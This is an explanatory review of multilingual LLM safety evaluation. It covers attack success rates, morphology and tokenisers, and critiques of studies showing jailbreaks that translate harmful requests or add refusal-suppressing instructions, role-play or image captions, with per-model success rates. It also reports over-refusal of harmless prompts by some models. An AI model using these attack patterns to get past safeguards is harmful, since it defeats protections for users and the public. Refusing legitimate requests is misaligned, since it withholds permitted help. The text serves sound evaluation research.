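# Safety evaluation beyond English: why results from English tests may not hold in morphologically rich languages

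## What a safety test measures and what makes a language morphologically rich

A large language model is a program that learns the patterns of written language from a very large amount of text and then produces new text. Chat systems such as ChatGPT run on these models, which can usually converse in dozens of languages. Because the training text contains much that could help someone commit fraud or build a weapon, developers train the model further to decline harmful requests while still helping with harmless ones. This further training is called safety alignment, and a safety evaluation tests how well it worked. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a test of refusals in Somali, cites a 2025 survey that found safety research to be strongly centred on English.

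A safety result in English may not hold in other languages. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, put 200 harmful requests in English to the open model Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and got no unsafe answers. When they reworked the requests and translated them into dozens of languages, the average share of unsafe answers rose to 13.7%. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the share fell from 13.0% to 5.3%. A gap like Olmo's could come from a shortage of training text in the other languages, from their grammar, or from a fault in the test itself. Separating these explanations first requires a clear account of what the test counts and what a difference in grammar might mean.

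### Why refusal can lag behind understanding

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model practises predicting the next piece of text across a vast collection of web pages, books and code. The collection includes many languages, some with very little text, and what the model learns in one language partly carries over to others. Alignment comes later and uses far less data. In a fairly typical recipe, Neuwinger and colleagues first train the model on a mixture of refusals and ordinary helpful answers, then show it pairs of its own answers and adjust it towards the better one in each pair.

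Existing alignment data is mostly English, so a model may have read enough Zulu to follow a request in Zulu but seen few or no refusals in it. The model may not have to learn refusal separately in each language, though. Neuwinger and colleagues found that their safety training helped in languages missing from the training set nearly as much as in the languages it contained. This carry-over is uneven and can fail at more than one point. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual safety, separates detecting that a request is harmful from activating a refusal, and a model could do one without the other.

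### From a request to a rate

A test begins with a set of harmful requests. The 200 in the Olmo example came from HarmBench, a public collection that many studies reuse. The tester can send each request as it stands or alter it first, for instance by adding a sentence that urges the model to comply. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a jailbreak attack as a transformation of the original request, with the unchanged request as a special case. Translation also fits this definition, which helps explain why papers on language gaps use the term "attacks" even when nobody is trying to trick the model. *SomaliBench Eval*, for example, optimises no prompts and only measures whether refusals carry over to Somali.

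The model then answers, and its answer can depend on settings, including any standing instructions and the amount of randomness in its choice of words. Neuwinger and colleagues removed the randomness by having each model always pick the most likely next piece of text.

Next, a judge reads the answer and scores it 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is not. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for stock refusal phrases, or another language model. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge's verdict from what the tester wants to know, which is whether an expert applying the safety policy would call the answer unsafe. The verdict is often a poor substitute. To limit the error, *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) uses a third model to settle cases in which two others disagree, and *SomaliBench Eval* has a native speaker recheck a sample of the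 verdicts.

Averaging the verdicts gives the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = answers judged unsafe ÷ harmful prompts sent

If the judge marks 12 answers to 200 prompts as unsafe, the ASR is 12 ÷ 200, or 6%. That figure is fairly rough with only 200 prompts. If the prompts were a random sample of harmful requests, the usual 95% interval would run from about 3.5% to 10%, so an ASR of 8% in a second language would not be clearly worse.

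The formula also leaves out how many tries each prompt gets. Suppose every prompt has a 6% chance of drawing an unsafe answer on any one try, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one unsafe answer in ten tries is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. A paper could report either 6% or 46% as the same model's "attack success rate". Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons are between unlike quantities such as these.

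ASR can be low for reasons that have little to do with safety. In *Lost in Translation?* (2026), the judge decides separately whether each reply is a refusal and whether it is harmful. Usually a reply is one or the other, but it can be neither if the model goes off topic or doesn't understand the request. Such replies still lower the ASR. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern in several low-resource languages, where ASR was lower without a matching rise in refusals. A reply that is neither a refusal nor harmful can also be a good outcome, as when the model steers the user to something safe. Most jailbreaking studies nevertheless treat safety and refusal as the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues note that this practice is increasingly criticized.

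Then there is the model that refuses everything. Its ASR is 0% and it is useless. To catch this, a tester needs a second set of prompts, all harmless, and a second rate:

over-refusal = harmless prompts refused ÷ harmless prompts sent

*Lost in Translation?* computes both its refusal rate and its ASR on harmful prompts, so the two figures can't show how a model treats harmless ones, although the paper presents them as capturing this trade-off. Neuwinger and colleagues made harmless versions of harmful requests by replacing the dangerous term with an innocent one, so a question about an illegal drug might become the same question about a kitchen ingredient. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave unsafe answers to only 0.4% of the translated HarmBench requests, but it also refused 31.8% of the harmless versions, and 45.1% of those in a second collection. Qwen3.5-27B had the same ASR on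 HarmBench but refused only 3.5% of the harmless versions.

Those refusal figures probably overstate how often the models refused harmless prompts. Fluent or native speakers with safety expertise checked a sample of the prompts and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some of the refusals may have been reasonable. Labeling errors are less likely to explain the difference between the two models, since both received the same prompts.

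### How languages build words

Languages other than English differ widely in their grammar. Linguists describe words as strings of morphemes, the smallest parts that carry meaning. The word *houses* has two, *house* and the plural *-s*. Morphology is the study of how morphemes combine, and inflection is the part of it that marks things like tense, number and person. In *Inflectional Synthesis of the Verb*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), Bickel and Nichols show that English marks the past tense with a suffix on the verb, as in *she painted*, but the future with a separate word, as in *she will paint*. A morphologically rich language uses inflection for much of what English expresses through word order and separate words.

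The traditional classification has four types that matter here.

| Type | How grammar attaches to words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating | Words hardly change; separate words carry the grammar | Yoruba *mo ti ka ìwé náà*: I – already – read – book – the, "I have read the book" |
| Fusional | One ending carries several meanings at once | Portuguese *fal-ei*: speak – first person, singular, past, "I spoke" |
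| Agglutinative | Endings line up in a row, one meaning each | Turkish *ev-ler-iniz-den*: house – plural – your – from, "from your houses" |
| Root-and-pattern | Vowels slot into a root made of consonants | Arabic *k-t-b* "write" with the vowels *ā-i* "one who does": *kātib*, "writer" |

The Portuguese ending *-ei* means both "past" and "I", and it can't be split into a part for each meaning. In the Turkish word, the boundaries between suffixes are clear, and a speaker can remove or replace one suffix without changing the rest.

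Real languages mix these methods. Arabic *yaktubūn*, "they write", contains the root *k-t-b*, but also a prefix and a suffix that attach much as Turkish suffixes do. WALS's *Fusion of Selected Inflectional Formatives* rejects the old scale from isolating to fusional because the scale combines several properties that vary independently, including how tightly a marker binds to its word, how many meanings it carries, and whether its form changes from one class of words to the next. The type names remain useful as shorthand, but a test designed to find out which feature of a grammar matters would have to record each property separately.

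Morphological richness is a matter of degree, and how languages rank depends on what one counts. In 1960 the American linguist Joseph Greenberg proposed using the average number of morphemes per word in running text. On his measure English scores 1.67, written Turkish 2.33 and Swahili 2.56. Bickel and Nichols instead count how many grammatical categories a single verb form can carry. The largest group in their sample, 52 of 145 languages, has four or five. They give English two or three, near the bottom of the range, and they give Finnish the same, although textbooks treat it as highly inflected. Much of Finnish inflection is on nouns, which take about fifteen cases, and a count of verb categories leaves these out.

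The same caution applies to Portuguese, which is clearly more inflected than English, mainly in its verbs, but far less inflected overall than Turkish or Finnish. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (Raihan, Puspo and colleagues, 2026) classes Portuguese as fusional, together with Russian and Spanish, Arabic as root-and-pattern, and Thai as analytic, a label close to isolating. A regular Portuguese verb has ten sets of personal forms with six persons in each, including a future subjunctive and an infinitive that agrees with its subject, although some of the sixty forms coincide and speakers in Brazil use fewer of them. Nouns are inflected much less. They mark number, and their articles and adjectives agree with them in gender and number, but Portuguese uses prepositions where some other languages use case endings. "In my houses" is one word in Finnish, *talo-i-ssa-ni* (house-plural-in-my),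 and three in Portuguese, *nas minhas casas*.

### Rich grammar and scarce data

Papers on multilingual safety often sort languages into high-resource and low-resource. These terms describe how much text exists for training, not a language's grammar or number of speakers. Yoruba, for example, is low-resource but has tens of millions of speakers. Four languages are enough to show that resource level and inflection vary separately.

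| | Much training text | Little training text |
|---|---|---|
| **Little inflection** | English | Yoruba |
| **Much inflection** | Russian | Zulu |

A study that compares English with Zulu changes both the amount of training text and the grammar, so either could explain any gap it finds. Comparing Yoruba with Zulu keeps the scarcity of text roughly steady and changes the grammar. Comparing Russian with Zulu changes the amount of text and keeps both languages morphologically rich, but their inflection works differently. Bickel and Nichols's entry for Zulu describes its markers as exclusively concatenative, meaning that they attach to a host word and can be divided into clear segments, while Russian endings fuse several meanings. The languages also differ in other ways. Yoruba distinguishes words by tone, Russian uses a different alphabet, and English has far more training text than any other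 language, including others classed as having much. Testing one language per cell can therefore suggest an explanation but cannot establish it.

Like Russian, Portuguese has plenty of pretraining text and a good deal of inflection, though less than Russian, whose nouns also take cases. A language with plenty of web pages for pretraining can still have very few examples of refusals.

### Tokenisers and fertility

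Before a language model processes text, a component called the tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary and do not always match words or morphemes. The most common way to build that vocabulary is byte pair encoding. It starts from single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large sample of text, joins the pair into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words in other languages are split into fragments.

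Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, illustrate this with one Arabic word that means "and they will recognise it". The tokeniser of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English, splits the word into eleven tokens, most of them single letters. As the researchers point out, that tokeniser was not designed for Arabic. The more recent one in Meta's LLaMA 3.1 produces only three tokens. A tokeniser designed to split words into morphemes produces five: "and", "will", "recognise", "they" and "it". LLaMA 3.1's produces fewer because it combines some of these.

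Researchers summarise such differences as fertility, the average number of tokens per word. Higher fertility means that a text takes more computation and fills the model's context window sooner. But fertility is a weak measure of how well a tokeniser suits a language. Alqahtani and colleagues warn that two tokenisers with similar fertility can treat word structure very differently. Fertility can also mislead when comparing languages, because one word in one language may correspond to several in another. The Arabic word above has a fertility of five even when the tokeniser splits it perfectly at its morphemes. Its English translation also takes five tokens, but has a fertility of one because it is five words long. Part of any fertility gap between English and a morphologically rich language therefore comes from the longer words, and comparing the total tokens for the same passage in both languages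 removes that part.

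## How much safety behaviour varies between languages

Two studies in 2023 found that translating a harmful request could be enough to get an answer. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful prompts, into low-resource languages and sent them to OpenAI's GPT-4. The model gave help that could advance the harmful goal for 79% of the requests. A request counted as answered if a translation into any one of several such languages worked, so the rate for a single language would be lower. The rate for high-resource languages stayed below 15%, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies.

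*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of about 300 harmful prompts with translations. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were roughly three times as likely to give unsafe content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. When a malicious instruction accompanied the prompts, GPT-4's rate of unsafe answers reached 40.71%. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) also found many more unsafe answers in lower-resource languages.

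Translation alone elicits far fewer harmful answers from newer models than from the ones in these studies. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, sent MultiJail prompts to more recent commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. The test used only the 47 prompts with the best machine translations, so 17.4% is about eight answers. Every model had its lowest rate in English, but the effect of language on harmfulness was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Language did affect how often the models gave irrelevant or garbled answers.

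Marx and Dunaiski contrast these results with the original MultiJail study's rate of 83.49% for GPT-3.5 in Swahili. That study tested prompts both with and without a malicious instruction. If the 83.49% comes from prompts with the instruction, the improvement is smaller than it looks.

### Plain requests

How much translation still matters depends heavily on the model. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models in ten languages, using the 200 HarmBench requests and 520 from AdvBench. GPT-4o judged the answers. Native speakers checked 100 answers in each language except Swahili, for which the researchers had not yet found a native speaker.

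The table gives the percentage of HarmBench requests that drew an unsafe answer. In the first six rows, the requests use no attack other than translation. The last three rows are for the same requests with a fixed set of instructions added to discourage refusal.

| | English | Spanish | German | Chinese | Arabic | Turkish | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
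| GPT-4o | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 6.5 | 15.5 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5 | 16 | 17 | 12 | 15.5 | 26.5 | 20 | 44.5 | 17 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.5 | 4 | 14 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 28 | 24 | 38 | 33 | 49.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 15 | 19 | 46.5 | 42.5 | 54 | 45 | 50 |
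| GPT-4o, attacked | 15 | 7.5 | 30.5 | 32.5 | 17 | 5 | 18.5 | 82 | 37.5 | 38.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, attacked | 0 | 14.5 | 30.5 | 45 | 8 | 44 | 16.5 | 13 | 47.5 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, attacked | 94.5 | 94 | 98 | 85 | 92 | 90.5 | 87 | 72.5 | 81 | 60 |

On plain requests, the rates of unsafe answers from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 vary between languages by no more than five percentage points. Sonnet 4 looks safer in Bengali, with three unsafe answers (1.5%) against twelve in English (6%), but these counts are small. On AdvBench the order reverses, with four unsafe answers in Bengali and two in English.

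The safety of the open models varied widely between languages. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 6% of the English requests and 54% of the Bengali ones. Models tended to be less safe in the languages in which they were less accurate on general tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.70. However, Llama-3.1-70B was less safe in English than in Spanish, contrary to the paper's statement that English is the safest language for the open models.

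The judge could also mark answers as invalid, and these appear to have been counted in the total, since every HarmBench rate is a multiple of half a percentage point. The rates therefore don't distinguish refusals from garbled answers.

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts the two separately. It covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yoruba and isiXhosa, and its judge labels each answer as jailbroken, refused or deflected. A deflected answer neither refuses nor gives the harmful content, usually because the model has misunderstood the request. The averages below cover sixteen models and leave out isiXhosa, for which some results are missing.

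| Answers to harmful prompts | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken (ASR) | 15.8% | 17.2% |
| Refused | 78.1% | 62.7% |
| Deflected | 6.1% | 20.1% |

Refusals fell in fourteen of the sixteen models, mostly because off-target answers replaced them. ASR alone hardly shows this effect of language. The most extreme case was GPT-3.5, whose refusal rate dropped from 56.3% to 17.8% while its ASR barely moved, because 44.1% of its answers in the African languages were deflections. ASR rose in ten models and fell in six. Claude Haiku 4.5's more than doubled, from 13.9% to 32.6%, whereas Grok 4's fell from 23.1% to 9.0% as it refused more often.

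Some of the drop in refusals outside English may have little to do with harm. GPT-5.2 refused 72% of a set of harmless English prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, but only 45% to 68% of their translations, depending on the language. That model refused both harmful and harmless prompts less often outside English. The other models showed no consistent difference between English and the African languages on harmless prompts.

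Three native speakers per language labelled a sample of the answers. The main judge, GPT-4.1, gave labels that matched the majority's for 79.8% of the Swahili answers but only 57.0% of the Amharic ones. Differences of a few points between African languages could therefore easily be due to judging errors. The fifteen-point fall in average refusals is harder to explain this way, although it depends on the same judge.

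### How attacks change the order

Once an attack is added, the order of languages from safer to less safe is no longer stable across models. Under the fixed instructions, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 5% of the HarmBench requests in Turkish and 82% in Bengali. The rates on AdvBench were similar, at 2.9% and 92.5%, so the choice of requests does not explain the gap. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the reverse pattern under the same instructions, with 44% in Turkish and 13% in Bengali.

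Atil and colleagues argue that attacks reverse the usual pattern, in which models are safer in languages with more resources. Averaged over the models, English was the safest language for plain requests and the least safe under their second attack, which restates requests in formal logic. Telugu was among the least safe languages for plain requests and the safest under both attacks. They suggest that a model may need to be fluent in a language to follow an unusual prompt in it.

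The results for individual models support this only in part. The logic attack succeeded more often in English than in Telugu on five models and equally often on Sonnet 4. The fixed instructions worked better in English on both Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B, but better in Telugu on the other three. The reversal under the fixed instructions therefore comes from the smaller open models, whose Telugu answers may be garbled more often. Lemofouet and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence that low-resource languages remain more vulnerable, without mentioning the reversal.

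When Atil and colleagues replaced words in the logic prompts with synonyms, the unsafe rate also changed considerably in most cases. Using one translation per language tests only one of many possible wordings, and a different translation might have produced a different ranking.

The same defence can also reduce unsafe answers in one language and increase them in another. The researchers asked each model to check its own answers for safety. On plain HarmBench requests, this cut Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe rate by 82% in Swahili but more than doubled it in English.

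Models can also rank differently from one language to another, even when both languages are high-resource. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) compared US English with Mexican Spanish on four models that accept images. The researchers work at Appen, a data annotation company. They used 363 adversarial scenarios, each in a text-only version and a version with an image, and had people translate the prompts. Nine native speakers of each language rated the answers on a five-point harm scale. Any rating above the lowest counted as a successful attack, so the success rates include mildly harmful answers.

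| Attack success | US English | Mexican Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |
| All four | 27.8% | 22.6% |

The most vulnerable model was Pixtral Large in English and Qwen Omni in Spanish. Applying the same correction to every model's English score would not produce the Spanish ranking.

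The effect of switching to Spanish also depended on the type of attack. Role-play's effectiveness fell the most, with its odds of success dropping by 55%. The odds rose by 58% for prompts that paired a harmful image with an innocent or ambiguous caption. Ford and colleagues think this is because developers calibrate safety training on English, which makes models sensitive to persuasion in English but much less so in Spanish, while images bypass this difference. But if the training had taught models to recognise English role-play as an attack, role-play should have worked better in Spanish, not worse.

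Role-play might become less persuasive when translated. Ford and colleagues reply that this wouldn't explain why harmful images became more effective. They also point out that if the Spanish raters were generally more lenient or stricter, all four models would have moved in the same direction. But the two panels could still have differed over particular kinds of content, such as violent images. No bilingual raters scored answers in both languages, so the study can't rule this out.

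The paper also compares these models with their predecessors and reports that attack success fell in three of the four families. However, it compares English results for the older models with results averaged over both languages for the newer ones. In English alone, attack success fell by about one point for OpenAI's models, rather than 4.5, and by about 12 points from Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large, rather than 21.

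### Who writes the prompts

Most of these prompts were first written in English, which matters because a poor translation can make a harmful request incoherent and an attack developed in English may work best in English. Marx and Dunaiski examined the translation problem using multi-turn conversations from a public collection of successful jailbreaks. They machine-translated the conversations and kept the 55 with the best translations. Native speakers then reworked the opening message of such conversations and continued in their own way, adapting to the model's replies.

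| Harmful answers | Machine translation | Human testers | Range between testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% (original text) | 88.1% | 79.5–93.8% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 86.7–91.0% |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | one tester |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 29.2–78.8% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 36.7–74.1% |

English had the highest rate in the machine-translated test, but the test was biased towards that result because the collection contains only conversations that had already worked in English.

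With human testers, the reported average jailbreak success rate over all five languages rose from 59.8% to 75.8%. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor in whether a jailbreak succeeds in a low-resource language. But the rate in English also rose, by 15 points, with no translation involved, so part of the increase must come from something else, such as the testers' freedom to adapt.

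The two tests also used different models. The automated test covered seven, of which Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most resistant. The human testers spoke to only three models, which did not include it. Leaving out a resistant model can raise the average even if nothing else changes. The 75.8% also seems to give more weight to languages with more conversations, because the simple mean of the five human rates in the table is 72.1%.

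Marx and Dunaiski also report a strong correlation between translation quality and jailbreak success, from 0.87 to 0.92 depending on how they measured quality, but it covers only four languages. If quality and success were unrelated, a correlation of 0.92 or stronger, in either direction, would still occur by chance about 8% of the time with so few languages. The languages with better translations also generally have more text on the web, so the correlation can't separate the effect of translation quality from the effect of scarce data.

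Better translation may well help an attacker, but the study can't show by how much. The two best isiZulu and isiXhosa testers had success rates close to that of the machine-driven English attacks, while the weakest testers did worse than the machine translations. Each model was tested in 9 to 26 conversations per language, so differences in the testers' skill could account for much of the gap between languages.

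*TukaBench* helps with the second problem because it includes requests that were not taken from an existing English benchmark. One part contains 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a widely used English collection, which translators translated without changing their Western setting. Another contains 343 requests that writers in Nigeria wrote in English, drawing on local institutions, conflicts and scams. Native speakers then translated these requests and adapted them to each language's region. The table compares ASR in English with the average over all seven African languages, calculated from the rates that Akinode and colleagues give for each language.

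| | JailbreakBench, English | JailbreakBench, African | Local requests, English | Local requests, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.0% | 15.0% | 23.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.0% | 2.9% | 9.3% | 12.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.0% | 32.1% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.0% | 7.6% | 19.2% | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0% | 4.4% | 19.8% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0.0% | 19.3% | 22.2% | 19.8% |

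All six models did worse in the African languages than in English on the JailbreakBench requests. On the local requests, the gap shrank sharply for GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 and reversed for three others. The share of requests answered in English changed most. DeepSeek-3.2 answered none of the JailbreakBench requests in English but more than a fifth of the local ones, while its rate in the African languages stayed at about 20%.

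Akinode and colleagues conclude that benchmarks made only of translations understate the risk. The same figures suggest that such benchmarks can also exaggerate the gap between languages, perhaps because models have become especially good at refusing familiar English prompts.

The comparison calls for caution because, before translation, the researchers removed local requests that GPT-5.2 easily refused, which would tend to raise the English rates. They did not apply that filter to a third set, in which they moved the JailbreakBench requests to African settings. DeepSeek-3.2's rates on that set were 12.0% in English and 20.3% in the African languages, a smaller gap than for direct translations. It refused 71% of these requests in English and 54% in the African languages, where many of its answers were off target.

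Mixing English into the African-language prompts, as many bilingual speakers do, led to fewer off-target answers. It didn't consistently raise the attack success rate, so understanding more of a harmful request may lead a model to refuse it.

### Agents that use tools

An agent is a model that can carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email account. Helping with a crime may take an agent a dozen correct steps, and it could fail at any of them if it misreads the language. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) tested agents in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu and found that languages other than English did not consistently make misuse easier.

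The researchers used 176 prompts based on 44 harmful tasks. For each prompt, an automated attacker tried up to ten plans, stopping when one succeeded. They then estimated a hazard ratio for each language. The hazard is the chance that the next plan succeeds after all earlier ones have failed. The ratio compares this with the hazard in English for the same harmful goal. If the hazard in English is 10%, a ratio of 1.5 makes it about 15%. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, with those that exclude 1 in bold.

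| Compared with English | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | **1.04–1.64** | 0.84–1.53 | 0.95–1.44 |
| Ukrainian | **1.11–1.79** | 0.83–1.65 | 0.73–1.16 |
| Urdu | **1.18–2.08** | 0.79–1.47 | 0.80–1.35 |
| Chinese | 0.84–1.29 | 0.73–1.38 | 0.76–1.20 |
| Hindi | 0.94–1.58 | 0.98–1.95 | **0.62–0.98** |
| Telugu | 0.72–1.37 | 0.87–1.69 | **0.44–0.74** |

Five of the eighteen intervals exclude 1, whereas chance alone would produce about one such interval. In these five cases, Gemini 3 Flash was easier to misuse in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, and Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse in Hindi and Telugu. GPT-5.1 shows no clear difference, but its intervals are wide. The one for Hindi is compatible with both no effect and nearly twice the hazard.

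The agents scored similarly on harmless tasks in every language, from 69.6% to 79.2%, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the lack of a pattern. Lower competence may still partly explain Qwen3-Next's lower hazard in Hindi and Telugu. Talokar and colleagues found that in languages other than English, it often called the right tools but got output that did not serve the harmful goal. The attacker was also Qwen3-Next, and if it wrote less persuasively in Telugu, its targets would look safer there.

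OpenAI's moderation filter, which works outside the model, reduced Qwen3-Next's harmful task scores by 12.5% in English and 17.2% in French, but by only 2.4% in Telugu. Instructing the model to behave safely had a more even effect, reducing the scores by 33% to 41% in all seven languages.

### Which patterns recur

The most dependable finding is that models refuse less often outside English, even when they don't give harmful answers more often. Large gaps between languages in harmful answers to plain requests occur mostly in weaker models, but some newer models still refuse less often outside English. Among the most recent models in *TukaBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 80.7% of harmful prompts in English and 79.9% in the African languages, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83.2% and 63.4%.

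The language in which a model is least safe depends on the model and the attack. Telugu was among the worst languages for Llama-3.1-8B on plain requests, but Qwen3-Next was hardest to misuse as an agent in Telugu. Pixtral Large was weakest in English, and a comparison of 61 model configurations also found some that failed most often in English.

Predicting results for an untested language from a related one is risky. None of the five studies from 2025 and 2026 tested Portuguese, for example, and results for its close relative Spanish differ between models. Under both attacks that Atil and colleagues used, GPT-4o was safer in Spanish than in English, while Claude Sonnet 4 was less safe.

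## How translation, misunderstanding and judges distort the comparison

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of a set of harmful prompts in English and to 15% of their Swahili translations. The model may refuse less readily in Swahili, but the gap could also arise because some prompts changed meaning in translation, the model misread others, or the judge scores Swahili answers differently. A single attack success rate (ASR) for each language doesn't separate these causes. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) try to separate some of them in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, using a method from educational testing.

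### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

Exam designers use item response theory to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is, both from the same table of right and wrong answers. A good student who happened to get the hardest questions then doesn't look weak. Zhang and colleagues treat language models as the students and harmful prompts as the questions, and count a safe answer as correct. Their formula for the probability of a safe answer is:

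P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ (theta) | How safe the model is overall |
| δ (delta) | How much safer or less safe this particular model is in this language |
| β (beta) | How hard the prompt is to handle safely, as measured in English |
| γ (gamma) | How much difficulty the language adds to every prompt |
| τ (tau) | How much extra difficulty this prompt has in this language: the cross-lingual safety gap |
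| α (alpha) | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |
| σ (sigma) | The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number x into a probability |

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. In an invented example where α = 1, θ = 2, and β and δ are both zero, the chance of a safe answer in English is σ(2), or 0.88. In a language with γ = 0.2, it is σ(1.8), or 0.86. For a prompt in that language that also has τ = 1.5, it falls to σ(0.3), or 0.57. If α were 2.72, the average that Zhang and colleagues estimated, the three chances would be 0.996, 0.993 and 0.69.

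τ is a remainder. It holds whatever makes a prompt harder in one language after the formula has accounted for the model, the prompt's difficulty in English and the language as a whole. A mistranslation, an idiom with no equivalent and a gap in safety training could all produce the same value.

γ also combines several possible causes. Scarce safety data could make every prompt in a language harder, and so could a feature of its grammar. Both effects would go into γ, and the formula has no term that separates them.

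Even separating γ from τ requires an extra assumption. If every prompt is harder in Swahili by the same amount, the formula fits equally well with a high γ or with a high τ for each prompt. To resolve this, Zhang and colleagues choose the 40 "anchor" prompts that behave most alike across languages and hold their τ close to zero. They also assume that most other values of τ are small.

They tested the choice of anchors on simulated data in which they knew which prompts had a gap. When the gaps ran equally in both directions, at most 4% of the chosen anchors were wrong. When half of the prompts had a gap and every gap made the prompt harder, 60% were wrong, which is worse than choosing at random. Weak safety training would tend to produce this one-sided pattern, and the method could then move part of the weakness into γ and make the gaps look smaller. In the real data, about 59% of the τ values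 were positive, which lies between the two simulated cases, although that figure depends on the chosen anchors.

### Models that fail most in English

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 commercial models at up to four randomness settings each, for 61 configurations. Each configuration answered MultiJail's 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages, giving about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 scored the answers from 5 for a clear refusal down to 1 for full compliance, with 0 for a missing, irrelevant or incoherent answer. Scores of 4 and 5 counted as safe and 1 to 3 as unsafe. The researchers excluded the zeros, which together with missing data made up 0.7% of the total.

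The share of unsafe answers was highest in English for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of Claude's five. OpenAI's models more often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

Settings of the same model behave similarly, so the 22 configurations amount to far fewer independent cases. The Grok configurations come from four models and the DeepSeek configurations from one. With one configuration per model, the count was 6 of 16.

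Grok might look safer in other languages only because it failed to understand the prompts. To check this, the researchers had a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, sort Grok's answers in four languages. The table shows how many answers reflected a failure to understand, and how the share of unsafe answers changed when the researchers removed those answers.

| Grok's answers | English | Bengali | Swahili | Javanese |
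|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to understand | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| Unsafe, before the correction | 22.0% | 12.3% | 14.7% | 15.4% |
| Unsafe, after the correction | 22.3% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 16.1% |

The correction changes each rate by less than one point, and English remains six to ten points above the other languages. Zhang and colleagues also read 300 pairs of prompts and answers from configurations that did worst in English. The English answers complied in detail, while those in low-resource languages were short refusals. A model that refuses has usually detected something wrong with the request.

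But the audit would have missed subtler misreadings. It classed an answer as a failure to understand if, for example, the model said it couldn't read the language, asked for a translation or wrote something clearly disconnected from the prompt. It classed any answer that engaged with the content as genuine, even if the model had misread a key word. Akinode and colleagues counted a broader category, deflections, which made up about 20% of answers in African languages. The two studies tested different models and mostly different languages, but the difference in definition alone could account for much of the gap between 20% and 2%.

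Another possible explanation is that MultiJail's prompts were first written in English and became less effective when translated. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely. They argue that translated prompts should be more unusual inputs and so make a model less safe, but the opposite happened in the 22 configurations. They add that the translations can't explain why Grok and GPT differ, because all the models received the same ones.

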